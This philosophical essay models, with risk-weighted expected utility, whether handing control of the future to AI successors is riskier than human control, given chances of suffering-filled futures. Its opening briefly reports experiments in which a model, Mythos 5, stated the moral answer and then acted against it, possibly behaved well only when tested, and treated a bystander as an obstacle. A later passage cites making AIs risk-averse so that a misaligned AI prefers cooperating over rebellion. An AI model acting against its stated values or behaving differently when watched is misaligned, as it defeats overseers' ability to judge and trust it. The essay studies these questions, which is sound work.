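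These experiments are strong evidence against judging a model's character by its conversation. Mythos 5 could give the right moral answer and then act against it, as could several other models to a lesser degree. This weakens the main everyday evidence that AIs are kind, which is how they talk to us. It also makes Bentham's Bulldog's first condition harder to meet, since a model that recognises tests may behave well only in tests. But the experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks and include no comparison with people. They also give no sign that any model wanted to hurt anyone. A model treating a bystander as an obstacle to its task is better evidence that AIs could cause suffering as a by-product than that they could be cruel.

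### How likely are suffering-filled futures?

Published judgements are few and disagree widely. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but admits that it doesn't know. It estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. DiGiovanni, who argues for giving the subject more attention, also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. But *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. Some of this disagreement may come from differing definitions, since severe suffering on an astronomical scale is more likely than a future whose total value is negative.

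All three judgements compare s-risks with extinction in words rather than numbers, so they leave a wide range of probabilities open. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100, as Pettigrew assumes, a comparable chance of a suffering-filled future would be about 100,000 times his own figure of 1 in 10 million, while "much less likely" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. In his model, a tenfold change in the probability of a suffering-filled future was enough to alter what REU recommends.

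Adding up estimates for each known route wouldn't give a better figure. Baumann warns that all his examples together may account for only a small part of the danger, because the worst possibilities may be ones nobody has thought of. A medieval scholar listing future weapons, for example, would not have included the atomic bomb.

Deciding on a handover is harder still, because it requires estimating the probability of a terrible outcome both under human control and under AI. Tomasik left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AIs would cause more suffering, and the work described here gives no firm basis for an answer. Cruelty seems the more serious danger under human rule, and indifference the more serious one under a misaligned AI. An AI that met all of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions might be safer than either, but the incident at AISI suggests that it would be hard to know whether an AI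 met them. Anyone comparing the two gambles should therefore assign each some probability of a suffering-filled future, and try several values for each.

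## What happens to caution about handing over when both futures can go terribly wrong?

Cruel rulers, war or the neglect of digital minds could fill a human-led future with suffering, but the usual argument for caution treats that future as safe and compares it with an uncertain AI future. A small model shows how much the argument changes when both futures can go terribly wrong. The model is original and its numbers are illustrative, but its utilities have a precedent in a worked example by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, which also uses r(p) = p² and assigns 100 to a planetary utopia, −100 to a dystopia and 0 to an extinct planet.

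| Future | Utility | Probability under a handover | Probability under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 100 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Modest | 30 | 0 | 1 − s |
| Empty | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Suffering-filled | −100 | 0.25 | s |

An option's tail is the terrible end of its range of outcomes. The human tail has size s, the chance that human control ends in a suffering-filled future, and the handover's tail is 25 percent.

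### When only the handover has a tail

Suppose first that s is zero. Human control then guarantees the modest future, worth 30. The handover's expected utility is also 55 − 25 = 30, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent, and any preference must come from risk weighting.

At k = 2, human control still scores 30, but the handover scores

−100 + 0.75² × 100 + 0.55² × 100 = −13.5

The great future is more than twice as likely as the suffering-filled one, but it gets a weight of only 0.30, while the suffering-filled one gets 0.44. Someone with this attitude would accept any guaranteed future worth more than −13.5 in place of the handover, including some that are slightly worse than nothing. Here risk aversion very strongly supports keeping humans in charge.

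### Adding a tail to human control

When s is above zero, human control becomes a gamble with a single step up, from −100 to 30:

score of human control = −100 + 130 × (1 − s)ᵏ

The table gives this score for several values of s. The last column uses k = 2.585, close to the most risk-averse attitude that Buchak considers reasonable.

| Option | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
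| Human control, s = 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Human control, s = 5% | 23.5 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 13.9 |
| Human control, s = 10% | 17 | 11.0 | 5.3 | −1.0 |
| Human control, s = 15% | 10.5 | 1.9 | −6.1 | −14.6 |
| Human control, s = 20% | 4 | −7.0 | −16.8 | −27.0 |
| Human control, s = 25% | −2.5 | −15.6 | −26.9 | −38.2 |
| Handover | 30 | 5.7 | −13.5 | −31.1 |
| Empty future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, everyone agrees about human control, whatever their attitude to risk. By the sixth row, their scores are more than 35 points apart. Buchak (2019) argues more generally in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that differences in attitude to risk matter most when the worst outcomes are much worse than the others and the choice is made only once.

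As s rises, human control eventually falls below both the handover and the empty future, and which it falls below first depends on k.

| k | Human control falls below the handover when s passes | Human control falls below the empty future when s passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23.1% |
| 1.5 | 12.9% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| 2.585 | 21.8% | 9.7% |

As risk aversion increases, the figures in the two columns move in opposite directions. The empty future scores zero whatever one's attitude to risk, but human control scores lower as risk aversion rises, so a smaller tail is enough to make it worse than the empty future. Greater risk aversion also lowers the handover's score, usually by more, because the handover's tail is larger than the human one throughout the range that matters here. Human control can therefore have a larger tail than it could at lower risk aversion and still be better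 than the handover.

The ranking of the handover and the empty future changes at k of about 1.64, where the handover scores zero. At that level, Sheila, the birdwatcher, would trade an even chance of 100 species for 32 guaranteed ones. Someone less risk-averse than that ranks the handover above the empty future, so as the human tail grows, they first switch to the handover. Someone more risk-averse ranks it below the empty future, so they first switch to the empty future and never make the handover their top choice, however bad human control becomes.

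But an empty future may not be an option anyone can or should choose. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain why ranking it above survival is no reason to seek extinction. If the choice is only between human control and a handover, then at k = 2 a risk-averse person should keep humans in charge until s reaches 18.4 percent. When s is between 12.3 and 18.4 percent, this person ranks both options below an empty future, but human control is less bad.

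Few people could give a single figure for s. Suppose someone thinks it is either 5 or 20 percent and considers the two equally likely. REU applies to the overall chance of each outcome, so the figure to use is 12.5 percent, which gives a score of −0.5 at k = 2. Averaging the scores for 5 and 20 percent would instead give +0.3 and wrongly rank human control above the empty future.

### A danger that both options share

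Some dangers don't depend on who is meant to be in charge. For example, a war in the next few years might bring a permanent dictatorship to power before anyone had handed control to AI or decided against it. For risk functions of the form pᵏ, a shared danger like this doesn't change whether handing over ranks above or below keeping human control, though it might seem to weaken the case for caution because human control would no longer be safe.

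To prove this, let −B be the worst outcome that either option can produce, and let V be an option's score before anyone takes the new danger into account. The danger brings about −B with probability s and otherwise changes nothing. It therefore multiplies every chance of doing better than −B by 1 − s. Raising a product to the power k is the same as raising each factor to the power k, so every one of those chances loses weight by the same factor, (1 − s)ᵏ. The weighted steps up from −B originally added up to V + B, which gives

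new score = −B + (1 − s)ᵏ × (V + B)

The option with the higher V still has the higher score unless the danger is certain, in which case both options score −B. The gap between the two scores shrinks to (1 − s)ᵏ times its original size. Each score also falls towards −B, while the empty future stays at zero.

With a shared danger of 10 percent and k = 2, the score for human control drops from 30 to 5.3 and the score for the handover drops from −13.5 to −29.9. Human control still leads, but by about 35 points instead of 43.5. At a shared danger of 15 percent, human control scores −6.1 and the handover −37.5, so both rank below the empty future, with human control still ahead of the handover. Raising both tails equally preserves caution about a handover, but raising only the human tail can reverse it.

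Adding the same danger to both futures leaves their total chances of suffering unequal. A shared danger of 10 percent raises the chance from 25 to 32.5 percent under the handover and from zero to 10 percent under human rule. If both totals were 25 percent, the handover would score higher at every value of k in the table. So, on these numbers, an opponent of handover who says that AI and human rule are equally likely to end in suffering can no longer argue from risk aversion.

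In Buchak's climate policy example, a difference between tails decides the choice. An industrious policy, which leaves carbon emissions unrestricted, gives future people a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −10,000 and otherwise 500. A precautionary policy reduces the chance of the same catastrophe to 1 percent but otherwise gives them 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. At k = 2.5, the industrious policy scores about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, and the precautionary policy is ahead at any k above about 1.18. Both policies risk catastrophe, but caution favours the precautionary one because its tail is smaller. By the equal-tail result, a further chance of the same catastrophe that neither policy could affect would not change the choice.

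The result covers only shared dangers that are at least as bad as anything else the options could produce. A shared chance of a good outcome can change which option ranks higher. If the modest future were worth 25, human control would be 38.5 points ahead of the handover at k = 2. But if both options had an extra 90 percent chance of the great future, the handover would lead by 86.3 to 85.8.

### Risk functions for which the result fails

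The proof works only for the form pᵏ. In *Parametric Weighting Functions*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008) study rank-dependent utility, the broader economic theory whose formula REU shares. They prove that if mixing the same chance of the worst outcome into two options never changes which one a person prefers, that person's weighting function must be a power function.

Many people's preferences do change. In a problem due to Allais, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and an 80 percent chance of $5 million. The second choice adds a 95 percent chance of nothing to both options, leaving a 5 percent chance of $1 million or a 4 percent chance of $5 million. Diecidue and colleagues report that a significant majority take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No power function allows both preferences.

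The function r(p) = 0.4p + 0.6p², under which Sheila would make nearly the same trades as at k = 1.5, does allow both if $5 million is between about 1.27 and 1.42 times as good as $1 million. Under this function, a shared danger can also make the handover score higher than human control. Suppose the modest future is worth 5. Without any shared danger, human control scores 5 and the handover 3.9. With a shared danger of 20 percent, human control scores −26.1 and the handover −25.2. The handover moves ahead when the danger reaches about 10 percent.

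This happens because p² shrinks faster than p as probabilities fall. A shared danger lowers all the chances of doing better, so the person chooses more like a risk-neutral person, who would have preferred this handover even without the shared danger. People who show the Allais pattern may therefore become less cautious about a handover as the general outlook gets worse. Experiments with money are weak evidence of how anyone would or should choose between civilisations, but they show that the equal-tail result isn't a general law of risk aversion. The reversal in the example required a human-led future worth very little. If the modest future is worth 30, human control still ranks higher under the same function for any shared danger short of certainty.

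### How safe a handover would have to be

The equal-tail result also lets us assess the handover without its tail, the 25 percent chance of suffering. Sharing that probability proportionally between the other two outcomes gives a 73 percent chance of the great future and a 27 percent chance of the empty one. This version scores 53.8 at k = 2 and 44.9 even at k = 2.585, both well above the 30 that a safe human future would score. On these numbers, a risk-averse person opposes the handover only because its tail is larger, and would support it if neither option had a tail.

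At k = 2, the handover is preferable if its chance of avoiding a suffering-filled future is at least 92 percent as high as human control's. AI developers would therefore have to reduce the handover's tail to below 8.1 percent if human control is perfectly safe, but only to 17.3 percent if human control has a 10 percent tail. The required ratio is 86 percent at k = 1.5 and 96 percent at k = 2.585, so the most risk-averse person in the table would accept a tail of at most 4.1 percent if human control is perfectly safe.

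Many people would put the chance of a terrible future far below these figures for both options. The case for caution then depends on the terrible future being much worse. Suppose human control is safe and handing over has a 1 percent chance of leading to the suffering-filled future. At k = 2, human control has the higher risk-weighted expected utility only if that future's utility is below about −1,140, making it more than eleven times as bad as the great future is good. People who think pain can be far worse than pleasure is good may accept that, but those who treat the two extremes as equal and opposite, as Pettigrew does, would need some other reason to oppose such a handover.

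### What is the modest future worth?

Lowering the modest future's value from 30 to 3 greatly changes how dangerous human control can be before handing over becomes the better choice. All figures are for k = 2.

| Value of the modest future | Human control falls below the empty future when s passes | Human control falls below the handover when s passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 11.3% |
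| 30 | 12.3% | 18.4% |
| 60 | 20.9% | 26.5% |

There are serious arguments for the lower values. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with hardly any suffering among animals or digital beings. Even this future could miss most of the achievable value through a single moral mistake, such as settling too little of space or adopting a mistaken account of what makes a life go well. The essay suggests treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. If there were five, and a society achieved 80 percent of the best possible result on each, its future would be worth about 33 on a scale where the best is 100. At 50 percent on each, it would be worth about 3. A fairly ordinary disagreement about how well people will do on each factor could therefore explain the difference between the first and third rows of the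 table.

But the argument doesn't show that people in charge would fail to reach a great future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The model gives human control no chance of a great future, which is probably too pessimistic. Even so, adding a fairly small chance of one does little to reassure a risk-averse person. At s = 10 percent and k = 2, moving 20 percentage points from the modest future to the great one adds 14 to human control's expected utility but raises its score only from 5.3 to 8.1. If the modest future is worth 3, the same change raises the largest tail at which human control still scores above the empty future from 1.5 to 3.4 percent.

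The value assigned to the modest future also depends on how it is derived. *No Easy Eutopia* defines amounts of value through gambles, so that the best future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the best future or near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. Suppose someone judges that a guaranteed modest future is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the great future with the empty future otherwise. Under expected utility, the modest future is then worth 30. Under REU with k = 2, the gamble scores 0.3² × 100 = 9, so the modest future is worth 9. On this view, the 30 partly reflects a dislike of the gamble, and applying risk weighting to it counts the same caution twice. With the corrected value of 9, human control falls below the empty future at s = 4.2 percent instead of 12.3 percent.

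### How bad is the terrible future?

So far, the suffering-filled future has had the same value under human and AI control, but Davidson's essay for Forethought gives reasons to think it might be worse under human control. Suppose s is 10 percent, k = 2 and the handover is unchanged. Human control then ranks below the empty future if its terrible outcome is worse than about −128, and below the handover if that outcome is worse than about −199. So the misery under human control would have to be about twice as bad as the misery AI might cause before its severity alone reversed the choice.

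If the terrible future is worse under both kinds of control, the case for caution gets stronger. At −200 for both, human control scores −13.7 and the handover −57.3. The handover is more likely to lead to the terrible future, so its score falls further when that future gets worse. If we discovered that suffering could be more intense than anyone had assumed, human control would therefore fall below the empty future, but its lead over the handover would grow.

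In the comparison with the empty future, the modest future's value and the terrible future's badness matter only in proportion to each other. Doubling the badness of the terrible future has the same effect as halving the value of the modest one. When the modest future is worth m, the terrible one −B, and m is small beside B, human control falls below the empty future at roughly

s = m ÷ (k × B)

Doubling the risk aversion halves the danger that human control can carry. Pettigrew's utilities make m a hundred-millionth of B. At k = 1.5, and leaving the great future aside, survival ranks below extinction once the chance of misery exceeds about 1 in 150 million. He assumes a chance of 1 in 10 million, which is fifteen times as high. His conclusion has the same source as the one drawn here from round numbers, but the two differ in scale because he thinks an ordinary future is worth so little compared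 with how bad the worst one would be.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table starts from k = 2 and s = 10 percent and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Human control | Handover | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | −13.5 | Human control |
| Human tail rises from 10% to 20% | −16.8 | −13.5 | Empty future |
| Handover's tail falls from 25% to 15%, with the difference going to the empty future | 5.3 | 2.5 | Human control |
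| Modest future worth 3 | −16.6 | −13.5 | Empty future |
| Terrible future worth −200 under human control only | −13.7 | −13.5 | Empty future |
| Terrible future worth −200 under both | −13.7 | −57.3 | Empty future |
| Great future worth 200 | 5.3 | 16.8 | Handover |
| 10% chance that human control ends in the empty future, taken from the modest one | 0.2 | −13.5 | Human control |
| k = 1.5 | 11.0 | 5.7 | Human control |
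| k = 2.585 | −1.0 | −31.1 | Empty future |

Changing k within the range shown never puts the handover ahead of human control. It does change whether human control ranks above the empty future, but only because the two scores were close to begin with. Raising k across the whole range, from 1 to 2.585, shrinks the tail at which human control falls below the empty future from 23.1 to 9.7 percent, a factor of about 2.4. Cutting the modest future's value from 30 to 3 shrinks it by a factor of eight. People debating whether survival under human control is worth having should probably argue less about how risk-averse to be and more about how good an ordinary future would be.

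The value of the great future still matters a good deal. At k = 2, doubling it raises the value of handover by 30 points, because a 55 percent chance still gets substantial weight, unlike the remote chance in Pettigrew's model. Supporters of handover who are confident that AI successors would probably create something magnificent can therefore still appeal to how valuable that future would be, even to a fairly risk-averse audience.

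The choice between human control and a handover depends mostly on how the two tails compare. Evidence that a suffering-filled future is more likely than people think doesn't favour either option until someone shows which kind of control makes it more likely, and the available evidence is weakest on that comparison. With the starting numbers in the table, the estimate of the human tail would have to be more than eight percentage points too low to reverse the choice. An estimate that was also too low, but by less than two and a half points, would be enough to put human control below the empty future.

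## Whose attitude to risk should decide?

If the chance of a suffering-filled future is 10 percent under human control and 25 percent under a handover, with the other numbers in the model unchanged, anyone with k below about 1.34 should prefer the handover and anyone with a higher k should prefer human control. We could use the attitude to risk of the people affected if they all shared one, but reasonable people differ, most of those affected don't exist yet, and some of them may be AIs.

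### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

Buchak starts with choices made for one other person. Under her Risk Principle, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". The person then can't reasonably complain that we gave too little weight to avoiding a bad outcome. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back don't work. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. Tastes have no such default, so if we're buying ice cream for a friend and vaguely remember that he once chose vanilla, that is reason enough to buy vanilla.

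Buchak extends the principle to future people, whose attitudes to risk we don't know. She argues that we can't use present people's attitudes instead, because future people haven't authorised us to decide for them and we have no good evidence that their attitudes will resemble ours. She concludes that when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give much more weight to the worse outcomes.

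In Buchak's climate example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad for future people as for present ones. On her numbers, the industrious policy is better for present people at every k from 1 to the limit she considers reasonable, so the case for precaution comes from future people. She argues that future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake, so the group's choice can be no riskier than an even balance between present and future people. With the tails given above, an even balance between risk-neutral present people and maximally cautious future people favours human control, which scores 8.0 against −0.6 for the handover.

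A handover differs from her example in two ways. She is thinking of people who will live within about 200 years, while the futures compared here may last far longer. In her example, caution also takes relatively little from each future person. Caution about a handover could deprive future people of a great future, so it is harder to assume that they could never complain of too much caution.

### How cautious can a reasonable person be?

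The principle needs an upper limit on reasonable risk aversion. Buchak weights the bottom half of the outcomes five times as heavily as the top half, which gives r(½) = 1/6 and k = log 6 ÷ log 2, or about 2.585. She describes this ratio as very speculative, but notes that it roughly matches the extra weight people gave to the worse-off half of a group in a hypothetical medical choice. That choice is evidence about fairness between people and only indirectly about risk. Maximin falls outside the limit because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

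This limit fixes r only for an even chance, so it doesn't determine how heavily to discount a small chance. r(p) = p/9 + 8p³/9 also gives exactly 1/6 at p = ½, but on Pettigrew's numbers it favours the Happy Future Fund, while r(p) = pᵏ with k = 2.585 favours the Quiet End Foundation.

For each probability, Buchak's formal version of the principle uses the lowest value that any reasonable risk function gives it. If both of these functions are reasonable, this version adopts the near-total discount on remote chances. Anyone applying the principle to the long-run future needs a separate limit on how heavily a reasonable person may discount a remote chance.

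### The hikers

Pettigrew thinks this default is too cautious. Even if our evidence left only a one in a million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a risk, we would have to choose as if he were as cautious as a reasonable person can be, and so reject the risk. Applied to groups, the default would forbid a government from building nuclear power stations if any reasonable citizen could think them too dangerous.

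Pettigrew would give cautious people extra weight without letting them dictate the choice. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a summit. The leader must decide whether to attempt a treacherous section, where a fall would injure the whole group, and has no time to consult the others. All eight agree on the chances and on how good or bad it would be to reach the summit, descend safely or be injured. But three are cautious enough to want to turn back, and the other five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

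To illustrate the effect of the extra weight with invented numbers, suppose the summit is worth 100, a safe descent 50 and an injury 0, and an attempt has a 60 percent chance of reaching the summit and otherwise ends in injury. Five risk-neutral hikers value the attempt at 60, and three cautious hikers with k = 2 value it at 36. If the leader averages the eight risk functions equally, the attempt scores 51 and she should go on. If she counts each cautious hiker twice, it scores about 47 and she should turn back.

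Pettigrew's revised principle applies only when the choice might harm someone. In his example, a holiday in Budapest will certainly be very good, while one in Bucharest will be either good or wonderful. Under the principle, he may take a cautious friend to Bucharest, because even the worst result is a good holiday. When we don't know which people will exist, he would combine people's attitudes to risk within each possible population and then combine the results across populations, giving extra weight to caution both times.

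### Should other people's attitudes count at all?

In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that when we choose between gambles with other people's welfare, rather than our own, we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. In an earlier paper on altruism and risk aversion, Snowden (2015) allows that short-term caution may help donors stay motivated to give. That exception matters little for a decision made once for a whole civilisation. With the tails given above, Snowden's view favours the handover by 30 to 17.

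But if many attitudes to risk are rational, it isn't obvious why we must be risk neutral when we act for others. In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew (2023) argues that since utilitarianism doesn't determine which attitude to use, we should use one that we can justify to the people affected. He compares this to choosing for two people who have the same evidence but reasonably disagree about whether share prices will rise. Utilitarianism doesn't determine whose probabilities to use, so we need some that we can justify to both.

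Mogensen replies that any duty to justify our attitude to risk to other people must come from respect for them, not from the aim of producing good outcomes. A strict consequentialist recognises no such duty. This is a serious problem for Pettigrew's stronger conclusion, which he addresses to people who reason as consequentialists. His weaker conclusion is unaffected, because under it each donor uses their own attitude to risk.

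Johanna Thoma's survey of the debate, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022), shows that whether ignoring someone's attitude to risk harms them depends on what such an attitude is. In her example, one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by eighteen. A patient with k above about 1.12 should choose the certain loss. Suppose a doctor gives such a patient the gamble instead, and the patient loses no years. If the patient valued safety for its own sake, the doctor took away something that mattered to them. But Buchak understands an attitude to risk as a way of pursuing one's other goals, and on that view the patient got everything they wanted.

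Respect for autonomy might still require the doctor to follow the patient's attitude. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes Nicholas Makins's argument that medical decisions should reflect patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about results. Thoma is doubtful, because a cautious person may be happy to have someone bolder act for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also see little reason to defer to the kind of risk attitudes Buchak describes, except perhaps when the decision-maker is someone's legal proxy or elected representative. A government considering a handover might therefore owe its citizens some deference that an AI company does not.

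### Caution or consent?

Even if other people's attitudes to risk count, cautious attitudes may not deserve extra weight. Someone who misses a great benefit because we were too timid seems to have a complaint, just as someone harmed because we were too bold does. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why only the complaint about boldness should count, but defends the asymmetry on the grounds that it fits ordinary practice.

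Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose significant risks of harm without consent explains that practice better, though they don't insist that the duty exists. The hikers haven't agreed to the dangerous section, so the leader should turn back. A patient who has agreed to a risky but beneficial operation may have it, even if the surgeon doesn't know their attitude to risk. We may also give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the worst result harms nobody. Pettigrew gets the same answer about the raffle ticket only by limiting his principle to cases of possible harm.

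For a handover, such a duty would have to be comparative, because future people can consent neither to a handover nor to continued human control, and both might lead to a future full of suffering. If the duty is to choose the smaller risk of harm, it favours human control whenever such a future is less likely under human control. This would give opponents of handover an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's risk aversion.

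Some cases may also call for taking more risk. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that taking extra risks for someone is easier to justify when all the options are bad. According to Thoma, Hecht means gambles that might lift the person to a minimally decent life. This could support a handover to AI if human control were very likely to end in misery, but not if the chance of that is only 10 percent.

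### When the choice determines the attitudes

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most serious objection is that our choices affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk those people will have. Their two examples involve prospective parents. The utilities in this table are invented, with k = 2 for a cautious child and k = ½ for a bold one.

| Option | Child's attitude | Possible lives, equally likely | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = ½ |
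|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child earlier | Cautious | 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |
| Child later | Bold | 2 either way | 2 | 2 |
| Suburb | Cautious | 11 or −9 | −4 | 5.1 |
| City | Bold | 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |

In the first example, a child born during the parents' turbulent twenties would grow up cautious and might be very happy or very unhappy. A different child, born in their stable thirties, would be bold and have a merely satisfied life. Whichever child they have, the parents should have made the other choice by that child's attitude to risk, since the cautious child would favour the safer life and the bold child would favour the gamble.

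One solution is to score each option by the attitude of the child who would exist if the parents took it. Waiting then wins, by 2 to −5. But this solution fails in the second example, where the parents choose where to live before conceiving a child. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, but a child there would grow up cautious, while a child in the city would grow up bold. The suburb therefore scores −4 and the city 4.1, so the parents would have to choose the city, although it offers the same chances of slightly worse lives. The solution also breaks REU's requirement to use one attitude for all the options.

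Buchak's default avoids both problems as long as we can't tell which attitudes to risk each option would produce, because we then use the same cautious function for every option. Both problems can still arise when we know what those attitudes will be, and especially when we can choose them.

### Successors with designed attitudes

The designers of AI successors might be able to choose their successors' attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) treats an AI agent's attitude to risk as an important part of aligning it with people. A forum post of the same name contrasts agents that copy their users' attitudes with agents whose designers set or limit them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that companies test ways to make their models averse to risking resources, so that a misaligned AI might prefer being paid to cooperate over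 gambling on rebellion. An AI could dislike gambling with its own resources and still be risk-neutral about the value of the world, but a company that can shape one attitude might be able to shape the other.

If a decision about a handover deferred to the successors' attitudes to risk, their designers could therefore get the handover approved by choosing those attitudes. Suppose people have k = 2 and the designers build risk-neutral successors. If we score each future by the attitude of those who would be in charge of it, the handover scores 30 and human control 5.3. With successors at k = ½, the handover would score 60.8. The possible futures and their probabilities are the same in each case, and by people's own attitude the handover still scores −13.5. Opponents could likewise lower the handover's score to −31.1 by insisting on successors with k = 2.585.

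Bold successors might also take more gambles with the future once in charge. We should count this as a change in the probabilities of the four futures, and use the same risk function for both options.

Averaging people's attitudes with the successors' would not remove the problem. The score under an average of risk functions is the average of the scores under each function. With people at k = 2 and successors at k = 1, the handover therefore scores higher once the successors have more than about 59 percent of the weight. AIs that can copy themselves could easily reach that share. Giving cautious people extra weight, as Pettigrew suggests, would only increase the number of copies needed.

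The successors' attitudes to risk should therefore not affect the decision whether to create them or put them in charge. Their welfare still counts, since any happiness or suffering they experience is part of the value of each future.

### Present people, an average or agreement

If we set aside the successors' attitudes to risk, several candidates remain. The table compares them, assuming a 10 percent chance that a human-led future goes terribly wrong and a 25 percent chance that an AI-led one does.

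| Attitude used | Human control | Handover | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 17 | 30 | Handover |
| Present people, if their k is 2 | 5.3 | −13.5 | Human control |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude | −1.0 | −31.1 | Human control |
| Average over k from 1 to 2.585 | 7.8 | −4.2 | Human control |
| Average over k from 0.26 to 2.585 | 12.2 | 13.8 | Handover |
| Agreement over k from 1 to 2.585 | – | – | No verdict |

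Present people exist whichever option we choose, so no designer can create their attitudes to suit a handover, although persuasion might change them. Buchak would object that present people have no authority to speak for future people.

One could average over people or over attitudes. Thoma describes a proposal by Scharding that a public risk is justifiable if the average attitude in the population would accept it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention averaging the reasonable attitudes themselves, regardless of how many people hold each one. But someone must still decide which attitudes are reasonable and how to weight them. Giving equal weight to every k between risk neutrality and Buchak's limit favours human control. Extending the range to a k of about 0.26, which is as bold as her limit is cautious, slightly favours the handover.

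Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's other even-handed suggestion is to rank one option above another only if it is better on every reasonable attitude to risk. Thoma reports that Nebel and Buchak take a similar view of what is good for an individual, on which it is indeterminate which of two gambles is better for someone if the answer depends on which reasonable attitude is used. Designers can't manipulate this test by creating successors with convenient attitudes, and it doesn't favour caution over boldness, but it often leaves options unranked.

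For a handover, it would still give an answer in many cases. Suppose the human tail stays at 10 percent and the handover's tail varies, with its other two outcomes in their original proportions. For every k from 1 to 2.585, the handover ranks higher if its tail is below about 13.7 percent, and human control ranks higher if the handover's tail is above about 32.5 percent. Between those figures, someone's attitude has to decide, and present people's attitude seems the best choice because it doesn't depend on what designers build. Supporters of a handover could also avoid the dispute about attitudes by making its tail small enough for even the most cautious reasonable person to accept.

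## Is the risk one to the world's value or to the people who will live in it?

Even if everyone had the same attitude to risk, we would still have to decide what to apply it to. So far we have scored human control and a handover by applying it to the total value of the world, but we could instead apply it to how each person's own life may go.

Impartial risk aversion means adding up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then applying the risk function to the totals. Risk aversion on behalf of individuals means applying the risk function to each person's prospects and then adding up their scores. The order makes no difference under expected utility, provided the same people exist in every outcome, but under REU it can change which future ranks higher.

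### A suffering minority or an all-or-nothing gamble

Suppose the same people will exist in every outcome, and k = 2. In the minority future, it is certain that exactly 10 percent of people will get a welfare of −10 and the rest will get 5. Nobody can predict who will get −10, so each person has a 10 percent chance of it. In the all-or-nothing future, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone gets −10, and otherwise everyone gets 5.

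Average welfare in the minority future is certain to be 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so its value under impartial risk aversion is also 3.5 per head. By the same measure, the all-or-nothing future is worth only −10 + 0.9² × 15 = 2.15 per head. But each individual faces the same gamble in both futures, a 10 percent chance of −10 and a 90 percent chance of 5. Under risk aversion on behalf of individuals, both futures are therefore worth 2.15 per head.

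| Future | Expected utility per head | Impartial risk aversion | Risk aversion on behalf of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority suffers, nobody knows who | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.15 |
| Everyone suffers or nobody does | 3.5 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Minority suffers, everyone knows who | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When k = 2, a gamble's risk-weighted score is the average result of drawing from it twice independently and keeping the worse draw. This is because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. For a whole population, the worse of the two totals can't be lower than the sum of each person's own worse result. So the impartial score is never below the individual one, and the two are equal when everyone's fortunes rise and fall together, as in the all-or-nothing future.

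Someone with impartial risk aversion would accept a lot of certain suffering to avoid the all-or-nothing gamble. A guarantee that 19 percent of people will have terrible lives scores 2.15, the same as the gamble. In a population of 10 billion, that means 1.9 billion terrible lives for certain, compared with an expected 1 billion under the gamble. This would be a bad trade for someone who is risk-averse on behalf of individuals, because each person's chance of a terrible life would rise from 10 to 19 percent and the score would fall from 2.15 to −0.16.

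Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, uses the phrase "purely social, not individual" for a risk that doesn't come from anyone's having a greater chance of being worse off. The extra risk in the all-or-nothing future is this kind of risk. This could matter to the choice between human and AI control, because copies of a single AI may all make the same moral mistakes, while people who disagree make different ones. If so, impartial risk aversion gives some support to human control even when the expected amount of suffering is the same under both, but risk aversion on behalf of individuals gives none.

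The last row of the table shows a weakness in the individual procedure. If we know in advance who will suffer, for example because they belong to a class of digital workers, nobody faces a gamble. Each person's score is then their welfare, and the average rises from 2.15 to 3.5 even though the same number of people suffer just as badly. Anyone who thinks a permanent underclass is at least as bad as a lottery for the same places needs to add a separate principle, such as priority for the worse off.

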